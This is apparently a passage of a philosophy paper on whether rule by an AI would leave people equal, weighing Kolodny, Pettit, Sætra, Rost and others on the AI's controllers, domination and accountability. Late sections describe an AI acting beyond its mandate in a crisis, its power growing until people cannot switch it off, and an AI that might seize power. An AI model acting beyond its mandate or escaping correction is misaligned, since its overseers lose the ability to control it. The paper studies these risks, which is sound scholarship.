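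A bank's loan algorithm could easily fail these tests. Customers do not elect the bankers, they may have no way to challenge a refusal, and the algorithm may serve only the bank's interests. Sparks and Jayaram agree that such a system merely transmits its makers' will. But a public system might pass if the people's representatives installed it, citizens could appeal its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think such a system could be an ideal public servant because it would have no agenda of its own.

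They notice that if a human hears an appeal, human discretion comes back. They suggest that another machine could hear it, and add that automating only the first decision would still do some good, because first decisions have consequences. A man who spends a weekend in jail before a court releases him has still lost the weekend. But a second machine by the same designers would offer little protection against those designers. Citizens may therefore have to choose between removing human discretion and keeping a check on the designers.

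The second reply is much better than the first, but it works by leaving people in charge. Citizens elect the representatives who make the laws and commission the machine that applies them, so much of the equality in this arrangement comes from the elections.

### From applying the law to making it

Sparks and Jayaram leave lawmaking to people. To defend an AI that makes the law, one would need further premises, including at least these:

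- The AI is not itself anyone's superior.
- No human has more influence than any other over what the AI decides.
- The AI's laws do not rank some people above others.
- People can be equals without having any say in the laws.

Sparks and Jayaram support the first premise, for the systems they have in mind, by pointing out that those systems have no will. This would be harder to say of an AI legislator, which would have to weigh aims against one another, form plans and revise them when they failed. Such an AI might well have something equivalent to a will, and so be among the systems that Sparks and Jayaram set aside. A defender can instead appeal to Kolodny's condition that only natural persons can be superiors, which applies whether or not the AI has a will. But that condition rules out only inferiority to the AI, not domination by it. On Pettit's account a dominator must be an agent, and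 an AI with a will might be one.

Neither of the replies about makers establishes the second premise. Even if the first is right, the makers' will may prevail. The second depends on citizens controlling the AI's makers and being able to change what the AI does. If citizens have that control, they rule in the end, and the arrangement is a democracy with a very capable civil service rather than AI rule. If they lack it, the defender has to show that the makers lack control as well. Indirect influence also counts. Kolodny holds that people with more opportunity to influence the frameworks everyone lives under have greater power over others.

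The third premise is harder for an AI legislator to satisfy than for an automated clerk, because a clerk can work from a list of factors that a legislature has approved, while a legislator has to draw up the list. For example, a legislator might have to decide whether people without children should pay more tax than parents. Either decision treats some people differently from others, and telling an AI to be impartial does not settle which differences between people are relevant.

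The lottery argument supports the fourth premise. If the complaint is about standing below other people, and nobody stands above anybody, little seems to remain of it. But a parliament decides to hold a draft lottery, sets who is eligible and can end it, so citizens who have no influence over the draw may still have some over whether it happens. An AI that made every law would leave them no influence over either.

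In his replies to critics, Kolodny calls a policy democratic only if it plausibly carries out the will of the people, formed through a process that gives each person an equal opportunity for influence. AI rule of this kind would not be democratic in that sense, though its defenders could say that equality does not always require democracy. Anderson would disagree, at least about the kind of equality she wants, because her community of equals is democratic.

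### The magical decision box

People who object to an AI legislator may do so only because they expect it to govern badly. Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, removes that worry with a thought experiment about whether a society should use a box of unknown origin to find policies. People give the box information, goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it is much better than human experts at finding policies that achieve the goals, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how the box finds these policies.

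Sætra argues that a society should evaluate policies by its fundamental moral values and adopt the ones that do best by them. He concludes that if AI is better than people at finding those policies in some areas, such as complex economic questions, it should have the power to choose them there. His main example of what might be possible is the AI Economist, a system whose tax policies increased productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. He calls this defence "shallow" because it is incomplete without replies to objections, and he considers five.

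Two of these objections are about participation, and good policies alone do not answer them. The first is that people need politics to flourish, a view often attributed to Aristotle. Sætra replies that few citizens participate much in politics now, and that Aristotle seems to have ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. The second is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that AI rule might make people more equal than any democracy has, because they would all be equally free to debate society's moral direction and "equally deprived of participation in policy formation". This is close to the lottery argument. Being excluded from policymaking may still be bad for people, but if everyone is excluded, it does not make anyone inferior to anyone else among them.

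A third objection is that computers cannot be moral and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this, taken literally, would rule out brake assist in cars. The objection is also much weaker if we assume that the decisions are good, because we want moral decision-makers in large part to get morally decent decisions.

The fourth objection is that nobody understands the box. Sætra replies that politicians do not fully understand their economists either, and can judge both the economists and the box by results. He also reports the philosopher John Danaher's answer that living with a problem today is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Relational equality, though, depends less on how much people understand than on whether some understand more than others. Everyone is equally ignorant about the box, but the engineers of a company's AI might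 know things about it that nobody else does. Gowder's publicity requirement is meant to prevent that sort of hierarchy.

The last objection is that nobody would be accountable for mistakes. Sætra suggests holding the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise the AI and give it goals. The box has no known producers, so it would need the council. He says this council could be "small or large", but its size matters, because five people who set the goals for a nearly infallible policy-maker would have more power over everyone else than most cabinets have.

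Sætra goes further than Sparks and Jayaram by defending an AI that makes policy, but he insists that people must choose society's fundamental values through a democratic process. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for a food-donation transport service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

He argues that no particular group of people would have a reason to object to the box's rule if it were "a mystical device, not one created by humans", but he does not extend this to AI that people build. Such systems tend to reflect their designers' values, even when the designers do not intend it, and most of the designers work for profit. He notes that giving AI power means, in a certain sense, giving power to the companies and individuals who create it, so he wants people to supervise the AI closely, keep backups and be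 able to intervene. He also points out that many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble when behaviour changed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

We can alter the thought experiment to fit full AI rule. Suppose the box arrives with its own goals, which are good and impartial between people, and nobody can change them. This is like Case 3, in which a company set the AI's values and then lost all control, except that no company was ever involved. No human has more influence over the box than any other, and its laws put nobody above anybody else. If people can be inferior only to other people, then everyone under this box is equal. Anyone who still objects must object to the box itself, or to people having no say in how they live.

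Nobody will find such a box, however, because people have to build an AI, and the builders choose its goals and the data it learns from. Supervision of the kind that Sætra recommends may catch the builders' mistakes, but it gives the supervisors special power too, since they can overrule the AI even when it is right.

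## The case that the AI's controllers are everyone's superiors

Unlike the magical decision box, a real AI would have makers, and the standard reply to the argument that AI rule leaves everyone equal is that these makers would be in charge. The best version of this reply starts from Kolodny's account of hierarchy, which the argument also uses.

### The people behind the machine

Kolodny remarks that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". A judge hands down a five-year sentence in the name of the law, but the judge is a person who chose five years rather than four. If we likewise look past an AI's data centres and official notices, we find the people who trained the system, the people who own it and the people who can tell it what to do.

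Müller argued at a workshop in April 2023 that automating decisions would not make people equals, because the people who deploy the algorithms keep their power over everyone else. She lists decisions that algorithms can already make or soon will, such as how long a prison sentence should be, where police patrol, who qualifies for welfare and who loses a job. She grants that automating them can make rule more predictable and less discriminatory, but the algorithms only limit how the people who deploy them can use their power. For example, a police chief who used to send patrols wherever she liked might now send them where a program directs. She can no longer punish a street that has annoyed her, but she chose the program and can replace it.

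Müller's argument needs a principle linking control of a machine to superiority over the people it rules. Kolodny has one, called Supersession. As Sharp summarizes it, if A controls how B exercises power over C, then C is subordinated to A. For example, if a bailiff evicts whichever tenants the landlord names, the tenants are subordinated to the landlord as well as the bailiff.

It does little to help the defender of AI rule to object that Kolodny's B is a human official and that the principle may not cover machines. If the AI is a mere tool, all of its power belongs to the people who use it. If it is an agent that forms plans and weighs aims, it is like the bailiff, and Supersession applies for as long as its controllers can make it do what they want. In both cases, it is false that only the AI rules. The defender has to deny that the controllers have this control, perhaps because they have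 given it up.

Controlling a machine that has power over people does not always make someone their superior. A mayor controls the speed cameras she installs, but few motorists would call her their superior for that reason. The standard reply therefore also needs an account of how an AI's controllers differ from the mayor, which depends on what they can do and on what terms they hold their position.

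### Developers, owners, operators and specifiers

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. They find that the people who use an automated system to make decisions hold this power, as do the technical specialists and firms that design and deploy it. One of their examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that gives American judges risk assessments of defendants awaiting trial. The judge still decides whether to detain the defendant, but Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, gained influence over detention that used to belong to the state.

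An AI that ruled everyone could have at least four kinds of controller, though one person might be several of them at once.

- Developers build and train the AI. If they can retrain it, they can change the law without a vote, and they are likely to know its weaknesses better than anyone else does.
- Owners may never touch the AI. They hire, instruct and dismiss the developers and operators, so by Supersession their power reaches everyone the AI rules.
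- Operators run it from day to day. They decide what information it gets and when to override it or switch it off, so they can favour one person in one case, much as a corrupt judge can.
- Specifiers decide its values. They may be unable to single anyone out, but they settle for everybody how much privacy to give up for safety, or how much the young should pay to support the old.

Ownership is the least secure of these positions. Property rights depend on the law, and under AI rule the AI makes the law, so it could in principle abolish its owners' rights over it. Owners who want to stay in charge therefore need some practical means of control as well as legal title.

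Controllers can have power over people without giving the AI any orders. Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* counts the ability to withhold goods from someone, or to shape their surroundings, as power over them. Someone who can switch off the AI that runs the courts and pays pensions has a great deal of this power.

On Kolodny's account, the people in a company can be someone's superiors, though the company itself cannot. He notes that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave can be inferior to each member because of the power each has as a member. The same could be true of the directors of an AI company.

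Changing the directors every two years wouldn't help much either. Kolodny discusses restaurant servers who live on tips and so depend on the goodwill of customers they may never meet again. He tentatively suggests that a server is inferior to each customer in turn, for as long as that customer is in a position to tip. On this view, a regular change of directors would give everyone a series of superiors.

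### Separating the office from its holder

Kolodny thinks certain "correctives" can separate an office from the person who holds it. If the separation works, people are subject to the office rather than to its holder, and nobody can be inferior to an office, because it is not a natural person. This is why the mayor with the speed cameras may be nobody's superior. Could the same be true of the company in Cases 1 and 2? It can retrain the AI at will in both cases, but is exempt from the AI's rules only in Case 1.

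*Impersonal Justification* requires that an office serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative would, and better than any alternative without a similar imbalance of power. A reason is personal when it depends partly on someone or something being "mine." A father may help his own child before a stranger's, but he cannot justify having power over other people by saying that it benefits *his* child.

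Directors who say "we built it" or "we paid for it" are giving personal reasons. A better argument is that every AI makes mistakes, somebody has to correct them, and the company's engineers know the system best. This is a respectable impersonal reason for giving somebody the power to make repairs, but it does not justify a power to retrain the AI for any purpose. It also fails if a more equal arrangement would work as well, such as one in which the same engineers make the repairs and an elected body approves them. The exemption in Case 1 is even harder to justify, because a general exemption for a company's staff mostly benefits the staff, whereas an ambulance may go through a red light for the patient's benefit.

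Under *Least Discretion*, officials may exercise no more discretion than those impersonal reasons require. In both cases, a power to retrain the AI "at will" is nearly the opposite.

The same condition restricts officials' reasons for acting, even when nobody could fault the decision itself. In Kolodny's Car Wash example, a boss has good enough business reasons to dismiss an employee and good enough reasons to keep him. The boss tells him that he is fired unless he washes the boss's car. The employee is arguably better off than if the boss had dismissed him, since he can now keep the job. But the boss still wrongs him, because clean cars have nothing to do with the purpose for which bosses have power.

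A director of the AI company could do something similar. Suppose two valleys are equally suitable for a new airport, and she has the AI choose the one farther from her house. Travellers lose nothing, and the people in the chosen valley might have got the airport anyway, but they now have to live with it because of where she lives.

Kolodny also derives the duty to treat like cases alike from Least Discretion. He explains this duty as a limit on the official rather than as a matter of fairness between the people she serves. Once an official has granted Dee an exemption, she doesn't need the further freedom to refuse Dum the same one. An AI can meet the duty by applying one rule to both of them, but the company can undo this by retraining the AI between Dee's case and Dum's.

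Scrupulous directors who only ever retrained the AI to correct real mistakes pose a difficulty for the standard reply. Kolodny holds that superior power is unobjectionable if its holder *in fact* uses it in line with these two conditions, even if the holder could have done otherwise, so these directors might pass, at least in Case 2. Republicans would still object. Pettit describes an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but lets the employee say anything at election time. The employee speaks only by the employer's permission, and people under the scrupulous company would likewise live under good rules only by the directors' permission.

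On Kolodny's account, then, the case against well-behaved controllers rests mainly on *Equal Influence*. He reasons that if I have as much opportunity as anybody else to influence how a power is used, I can't point to anybody as the person I am under. In Cases 1 and 2, everyone can point to the directors as the people they are under.

Directors of ordinary companies also give orders to people who did not elect them, but those companies are subject to the law. Kolodny's principle of Downward Equalization, as Sharp reports it, says that equality at a higher level of decision-making tempers inequality at a lower one. A factory manager gives workers orders, but under labour laws that the workers have the same opportunity to influence, and outside work the manager is a citizen like them. When an AI makes the law, the only higher level of decision-making is the company that can retrain it.

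Kolodny may not think equal influence is strictly necessary. According to Sharp, *The Pecking Order* considers the possibility that the other correctives could be enough without democracy. If they could, a scrupulous company might control the AI without being everyone's superior. But Kolodny thinks the need for all three correctives is especially urgent for the state, and an AI that ruled all of humanity would be even harder to escape than a state. Honest directors alone seem unlikely to make up for that.

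### Why it is not enough for controllers to obey the rules

Case 2 improves on Case 1 by requiring lawmakers to obey their own laws, which Sparks and Jayaram discuss under the name "role-reversibility". This requirement gives lawmakers a reason to avoid harsh laws, because those laws may be applied to them. It also removes an insult, since nobody has to queue at a checkpoint while the company's staff drive through.

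The incentive is weaker when lawmakers live very differently from other people. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges often decide the cases of people much less fortunate than themselves, whose circumstances they are unlikely to share. If the AI abolished sick pay, the rule would apply to a director as much as to a cleaner, but the director could afford to take a month off sick without pay.

Even if the directors shared everyone's circumstances, they would still be choosing the rules. A man who sets a ten o'clock curfew for his household still runs it, even if he is always home by ten himself. Kolodny similarly argues that people who are unequal at work or in church can still be equals as citizens, but not if some of them decide what the state does and the others have no say. So the directors in Case 2 and everyone else are not equal citizens, even though they are equally subject to the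 law.

Kolodny rejects equal starting chances as the relevant kind of equality, though the directors might appeal to them by saying that anybody could have founded the company. He thinks a continuing freedom to leave a hierarchy tempers it. Sparks and Jayaram make a similar point about equal chances by imagining a society that picks its lifelong rulers at random while they are young. Everyone there had the same chance of ruling, but it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as the outcome of democracy.

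Being bound by the rules also does little to make the directors accountable. Suppose a director in Case 2 takes a bribe, which the AI's rules forbid. The AI ought to convict her, but the company can retrain it before the trial. This is like letting a defendant's colleagues replace the judge. The other directors might choose not to retrain it, because they dislike her or fear a scandal, but then everyone else is relying on those motives to hold her accountable.

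Blaming designers for an AI's decisions also works badly. Sparks and Jayaram observe that the further designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say they did not foresee it. They think this claim will sometimes be true and sometimes be a poor excuse. People outside the company will often find it hard to tell which.

### Whether good decisions entitle anyone to make them

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that even if the AI governs well, treats people fairly and is popular, its controllers have not thereby earned their position. Fairness concerns how someone should use power, while legitimacy concerns whether that person should have it at all, and they think we have to settle legitimacy first. Anyone who discusses how a company can make its decisions fairer, without asking why the company should be the one to make them, tacitly endorses its power.

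Popularity is no better as evidence that someone is entitled to power. Social scientists often follow Max Weber in calling an institution legitimate if people believe that it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy and contrast it with normative legitimacy, which an institution has only if it meets the conditions for rightful power. People's beliefs can be wrong, as they were about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until the public found out what they had been doing.

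They expect people to make this mistake especially often with automated systems. People rarely re-examine an institution that has become part of their daily lives. Automated decisions also look objective, and how they are made is often a trade secret. All of this would be more true of an AI ruler, which people would deal with every day from birth.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation needs fresh authority when it creates a new power or transfers an existing one to somebody new, as happened with COMPAS. They do not claim that every automated system is illegitimate. A firm that already has a lawful power to hire people may not need fresh authority to hire with software. They consider three possible sources of fresh authority: consent, public reason and democratic authorization. Consent often fails because people do not understand the systems and cannot refuse them. Public reason, or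 justification by reasons everyone can accept, leaves many questions unanswered. They are cautiously optimistic only about democratic authorization.

Some philosophers would reject the distinction and say that whoever governs best is entitled to govern. This view has some appeal in emergencies. If only one passenger on a sinking ferry can steer, she should take the wheel without a vote. But her claim lasts only as long as the emergency, and only if nobody else can do the job. A company that used this argument to justify permanent rule would have to show that no better-authorized group could ever run the AI as well. Its argument would be weaker if the AI did most of the governing by itself, because the company's own skill would then matter less.

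### How developers dominate users

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, starts from republican premises and reaches a similar conclusion about existing systems in areas such as health care and public administration. Maas distinguishes an AI system's "shapers", who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who include its direct and indirect users and wider society. The shapers come to dominate the affected in three ways.

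- They make the decisions about the system, and these decisions affect everyone else.
- The technology has limitations, such as the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its results, which leave gaps in accountability.
- The surrounding social structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for the affected to challenge them.

To see how these work together, suppose a hospital buys a system to rank patients for kidney treatment. The developer decides that patients who have missed appointments should rank lower. One patient has missed two because the bus from her village stopped running. Her doctor can see that she is low on the list but not why, so neither of them knows what to complain about. The hospital has a ten-year contract with the developer, and the patient can't reach another hospital or afford a lawyer.

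The developer's choice about missed appointments may not by itself amount to domination. A kidney drug company also makes decisions that affect patients, but regulators test its products and patients can sue. The ranking system is worse because the patient can neither find out about the choice nor do anything about it.

Stone and Mittelstadt would count a doctor who uses an AI system to make decisions about patients among those who have power. Maas counts users like her among the affected. Both can be right, because she has power over her patients and the system's developer has power over her. Full AI rule would remove the doctor as a superior but leave the developer.

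Maas does not think better engineering alone can solve this. Making a system easier to explain, or inviting users to a voluntary consultation, does not change the social and economic sources of the shapers' power. If the hospital's software could show the patient that she did not get a place because of missed appointments, she would understand her problem but still have no way to make anyone change the rule.

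### Whether AI controllers are worse than legislators

Defenders of AI rule can answer that every institution has designers. We don't regard the people who drafted the Massachusetts constitution, or those who write vote-counting software, as our rulers.

This is a good answer to the claim that designing a powerful institution always makes a person superior to those who live under it. It is less helpful in Cases 1 and 2, where the company can keep redesigning the AI forever. The programmer of a vote-counting machine works under election officials who can check the results and courts that can order a recount. Legislators are a better comparison, because they can also keep changing the rules everyone lives under.

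Legislators would usually have a better claim than the AI's controllers not to be everyone's superiors, mainly because voters choose them and can remove them. A bill also needs the support of many legislators who disagree with one another, while a few directors could agree informally to change the AI. Sharp suggests that, on Kolodny's view, spreading power among many offices should make it less objectionable, because each person then has less of it.

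Legislators also depend on other people to carry out their laws. Police officers may refuse to enforce an outrageous statute, and judges may strike it down. If the AI already did the work of the police and the courts, the company could enforce its decisions without needing any officer or judge to agree.

Outsiders can also see more easily what legislators have done. A newspaper can print an amendment to a statute next to the old wording. But retraining an AI changes a vast collection of numbers, and even an expert may be unable to tell from them how the AI will now treat people. Outsiders who do notice a change may respond too slowly. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies already escape state control because they operate across borders and develop new products faster than governments can regulate them. Hamilton's examples are advertising and social media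 algorithms, which govern nobody in the ordinary sense but can influence how people vote.

Hamilton sees no conflict between this complaint and the case for rule by automation, since Sparks and Jayaram defend only systems that citizens can control. That seems right. The two sides disagree more about how likely citizens are to control the machines than about the machines themselves.

None of the differences between controllers and legislators is inevitable. Suppose an elected parliament took over the company's powers in Case 2, debated every change to the AI in public, had independent experts test and report on the effects, and faced the voters every four years. Most of the complaints in this section would disappear, and the rest would be familiar complaints about parliaments. (Even in existing democracies, according to Sharp, voters may not be clearly at the top, because politicians and voters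 influence each other.) The standard reply is therefore an objection to the terms on which people control an AI, and it gives no reason to prefer human officials to machines. Anyone who would still feel subordinated by the parliament's AI, however well the parliament controlled it, must be objecting to something else.

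## The view that the wrong lies between people and the AI itself

Some people would object to living under a ruling AI even if a well-run parliament controlled it, or if nobody did, as with the magical decision box. They could not complain that its controllers were their superiors, so their complaint would have to be about the AI itself. They might object that it has unchecked power over them, that it has become a superior in its own right, or that they cannot hold it to account as they could a human official.

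### Why an AI can dominate people without outranking them

The complaint about unchecked power is the republican one, and Pettit's account of it starts from individual choices. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will, and Pettit thinks it is clearly objectionable when it affects "basic liberties", the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as what to say, where to live and which contracts to sign. An AI that could freeze anybody's bank account whenever it thought best would dominate everyone with a bank account, including people whose accounts it never froze.

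This definition does not compare the rank of the two parties. A mugger may have very little power in general, but Pettit thinks he dominates his victim while he has the upper hand. Kolodny's scale of rank includes only individual human beings, but domination requires only a will with power over somebody. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny says that republicans put "no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate", which may be "the will of a collective or artificial person". He was probably thinking of states and firms, which lawyers call artificial persons, but the definition also covers a machine if the machine has a will.

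Pettit does not discuss AI in this paper, so applying his ideas to it goes beyond what he wrote. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents are "plan-making" and work out what to do in situations that nobody listed in advance, as a local council does when it looks for ways to reduce dangers to the public. Others are "plan-taking" and have a ready response to each of a limited number of situations, like Pettit's team of lifesavers, who know what to do about a rip current or a swimmer with cramp.

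A red-light camera is at most a plan-taking agent, while an AI that wrote the laws would be a plan-making one. Pettit's definition of an agent does not mention consciousness or feeling, so even fairly simple systems might meet it, contrary to what Sparks and Jayaram assume. In earlier work Pettit denied that plan-taking teams have a will, but he sets that restriction aside here. He says the lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A camera that can only fine drivers for crossing on red has nothing like that power, but an AI legislator could have a great deal of it.

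Pettit adds that an agent must be aware of its power to dominate. The reason for this condition is that an agent cannot use a power at will if it does not know about it. An AI that keeps track of which orders the police will obey can use its power at will, even if one doubts that it is aware of anything.

### What impartiality does and does not prevent

Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens. *Corralling* power lets it force people to live within its borders or stop them from leaving. *Discriminatory* power lets it deal with individuals as it likes, without treating like cases alike. *Discretionary* power lets it choose as it likes which laws to impose on everybody. An AI that governed the whole world impartially might have all three.

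Everyone has to live under some state, but Pettit attributes this to historical necessity rather than to any state's power, so he does not think this alone means that a state corrals people. A Norwegian who dislikes Norway's laws cannot live without a state, but may be able to move to Portugal. Nobody could move away from an AI that governed everywhere, and no historical necessity requires a single AI to govern everyone. The AI could leave some territories to govern themselves, but this would end its power to corral people only if it could not take those territories back.

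An impartial AI seems to pose the least risk of discrimination, but much depends on why it is impartial. Pettit asks what a ruler could do if its will turned against someone, and he would want a constitution with independent courts to stop it. An AI has no power to discriminate if a separate system, which it cannot alter, blocks any order that treats like cases differently. If it is impartial only because it values impartiality, its subjects are more like slaves with a kind master, because it could discriminate if its values changed.

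A defender of AI rule could object that a kind master may change his mind, while we are supposing that the AI never will. Pettit would answer that the probability of interference is one ground for concern and being under somebody's power is another, which remains however low the probability falls. This answer is more convincing about a man than about an AI. We can easily imagine a kind man deciding to be cruel, but it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to decide against the only values it has.

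Impartiality does not limit the AI's discretionary power. The AI could ban alcohol, abolish inheritance or make everyone learn Mandarin while treating all its subjects alike. Pettit's remedies for such power are elections and the freedom to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Unless these remedies give the people the last word, the AI still has discretionary power.

He also uses his idea of "tough luck" to test whether citizens have enough control. If a woman learns that the state will build a prison behind her house, she should have good reason to think she was just unlucky. The system can pass even if some official disliked her, as long as its proper operation would have put the prison there anyway.

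An impartial AI has nothing against the woman and looked only at drainage and land prices, but it still seems truer to Pettit's purposes to say that it fails his test. Otherwise a sincerely benevolent king would pass too. Pettit designed the test for systems in which citizens share control. It compares what the officials wanted with what the system would have produced regardless, which makes sense when voters, courts and a constitution can hold officials to a result. Under AI rule, the AI's judgment is the system. The woman can say that nobody was out to get her, but only the AI's own judgment protected her from anyone who might have been.

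### Whether anyone can escape domination

Kolodny thinks the republican complaint applies far too widely. If any will, including a group's, can dominate you merely by being able to interfere with you, then your neighbours dominate you, because together they could overpower you. A constitution would not help, because any body strong enough to check the state could also let the state attack you, and so would dominate you too. If Kolodny is right, people under AI rule are dominated, but so is everyone else, and the complaint gives nobody a reason to prefer democracy.

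In reply, Pettit distinguishes what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might come to exist. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. The group already dominates you if each knows that the others would back him in telling you to get out. If they don't know they would support one another, you are at risk of domination but not yet dominated.

He thinks the citizens of a democracy are a plan-taking team. They have ready procedures for voting out a government or taking it to court, but none for jointly persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them joint power to attack cyclists. And having a plan for checking the government doesn't mean that citizens also have a plan for ceasing to check it.

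This answers the claim that domination is literally everywhere. But it makes domination depend on what the people in the café know about one another, and their victim may be unable to tell what they know. Kolodny also objects that a group's power is likely to become known. Pettit accepts this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

The dispute matters less for an AI that already runs the courts and the police, because it can act without first organizing itself. By contrast, on Pettit's view, an AI in a laboratory that might one day seize power does not dominate the public now, though it is a danger to take as seriously as its probability warrants. Even someone who sides with Kolodny could say that domination comes in degrees, and that a ruling AI has much more usable power over people than their disorganized neighbours do.

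Pettit's picture of a team also suggests how people might check an AI without creating another master. They could agree in advance to vote every five years on whether the AI should continue to rule. They would need a procedure that the AI could not block, but they would not need a mind as good as the AI's.

### Rule by a mind that people cannot follow

A vote of this kind does little good if the voters cannot tell how well the AI is governing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. This assumption still holds in existing institutions, even where expertise is unequal. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from staff economists they can question the bankers and see whether inflation is on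 target.

Rost tests the assumption on a fairly favourable case. In this case, a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human or human institution, has authority over one limited area, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

Even so, Rost finds that the arrangement fails in four ways, however people set it up. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. One is that the AI's mandate tends to expand. For example, a crisis may lead the AI to act beyond its mandate, and people may then approve what it did because it worked. The other is that everything depends on a single system. Rost argues that the remaining two failures require new political theory.

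Public reason requires rulers to justify their power by reasons that all citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. The risk-assessment algorithm COMPAS is opaque because its developer claimed trade secret protection. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it. People might be unable to understand a superintelligent AI's reasoning even if they could inspect every step. Restricting the AI to reasoning that people can follow would remove the advantage for which they gave it power.

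The other is non-domination. Republican theorists usually deal with a dominating institution by replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate. If the AI's power comes from its greater ability, neither remedy will remove the source of that power. The people may have a legal right to switch the AI off and still be unable to do it.

Rost adds that an AI's superiority could disable several safeguards at once. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature, which may have a say in who runs it, so each safeguard can work when another fails. But if the overseers cannot assess what the AI does, they cannot judge its explanations, question it effectively or know when to impose a penalty.

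Someone might object that a ruler Rost has defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail democratic standards. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This reply is weak because those institutions are all human, so their results are little evidence of whether a superhuman ruler could ever pass. Rost's better reply is that applying the standards to such a ruler is useful because it exposes an assumption behind them.

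People can also judge results without following the reasoning behind them, as a patient knows whether she can walk after an operation. Rost accepts this when the gap in ability is moderate, but thinks a superintelligent ruler could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone otherwise. This objection seems right about thirty years of economic policy, but less convincing about whether the trains run or whether the police beat up someone's brother.

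Whether people rank below an AI that has power over them depends on what sort of thing the AI is. A gap in ability is not enough to make it their superior, since a chess program can beat everybody without outranking anyone. A large gap does not make ranking impossible either, because a dog has a master. The gap does make it harder for people to control the AI.

### Whether an AI could be a superior person

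Kolodny's condition that only natural persons can be superiors is easy to accept when it rules out firms, states and traffic lights, but harder to accept if an AI could also be a person, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons*. They use the philosopher John Rawls's account, on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

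They do not think that current systems have these powers or that future ones will develop them on their own, but developers may soon be able to build them in on purpose. Such an AI would not need to be superintelligent, since ordinary humans are persons. It would need to last, because people exercise the moral powers over a whole life. A system that ran for a few minutes might be a poor candidate for personhood even if it were sentient, and an AI that had governed for forty years would be a better one.

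Their topic is what artificial persons would be owed, not whether such persons could be superiors, but the argument raises doubts about Kolodny's condition. His point about collectives does not apply to a single artificial person, and his other conditions for inferiority could easily hold. People would deal with the AI regularly, everyone would know which party ranked higher, and people might fear its decisions or be grateful for them.

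Suppose an android with a sense of justice and ambitions of his own has reigned as king for thirty years, and his subjects have always known what he is. They bow when he passes and send him gifts at New Year. It would be strange to tell them that nobody is above them because their king was manufactured.

Kolodny might answer that our dislike of being under others comes from our history as social animals. Pettit quotes him as tracing it to the "pecking order in other social animals", which symbols and self-consciousness have since transformed. On this view, only creatures of roughly our kind can compete for rank. But the origin of a feeling does not settle what it is rightly about. If people feel humbled by a machine that gives them orders, we still have to ask whether they are mistaken.

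Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set out four possible responses to artificial persons: to add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, to abandon it, to extend the same rights and duties to artificial persons as to humans, or to accept them as persons while rethinking what each kind owes the other. If artificial persons had the same political standing as humans, an AI that ruled everyone would be a monarch, since an equal citizen gets only one vote.

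If a superior must be sentient, an AI without feelings cannot be one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that political principles should not depend on theories of consciousness that reasonable people reject. Requiring sentience would also have the odd result that people could follow the same ruler's orders for decades and be unable to find out whether they were its inferiors, because nobody could tell whether it had feelings.

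They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons and rethink what everyone owes one another, because these persons would differ from humans in their identity, in what keeps them in existence and in their motives for cooperating. This leaves the question of rank unsettled. A ruling AI that runs as ten thousand copies could be one person, ten thousand persons, or something like a committee. If it is a committee, Kolodny can again say that an individual cannot rank below it. So the natural-person condition may survive for some AI systems, but the word "natural" is not enough to justify it.

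If the AI were a person, it would also have complaints of its own. If a company can retrain an artificial person at will, the company's people have the kind of power over it that masters have over slaves. Someone who objects to an AI monarch because it is a person should also object to anyone owning it.

### Judges who can never be defendants

People can feel uneasy when an AI sentences somebody to prison, even if the AI is not a person and has no power of its own. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an explanation that does not depend on machines making mistakes, because they expect machines to improve. They base democratic equality on role-reversibility, which means that the person who decides and the person affected must always be able to trade places. They apply this to everyone who makes decisions, not only to lawmakers.

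Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. A juror who convicts someone of fraud could one day be on trial herself. This gives the verdict what they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and lets citizens see it as something they do to themselves. An AI cannot go to prison, so its verdict always comes from outside the group of people who could be convicted. They say the courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants.

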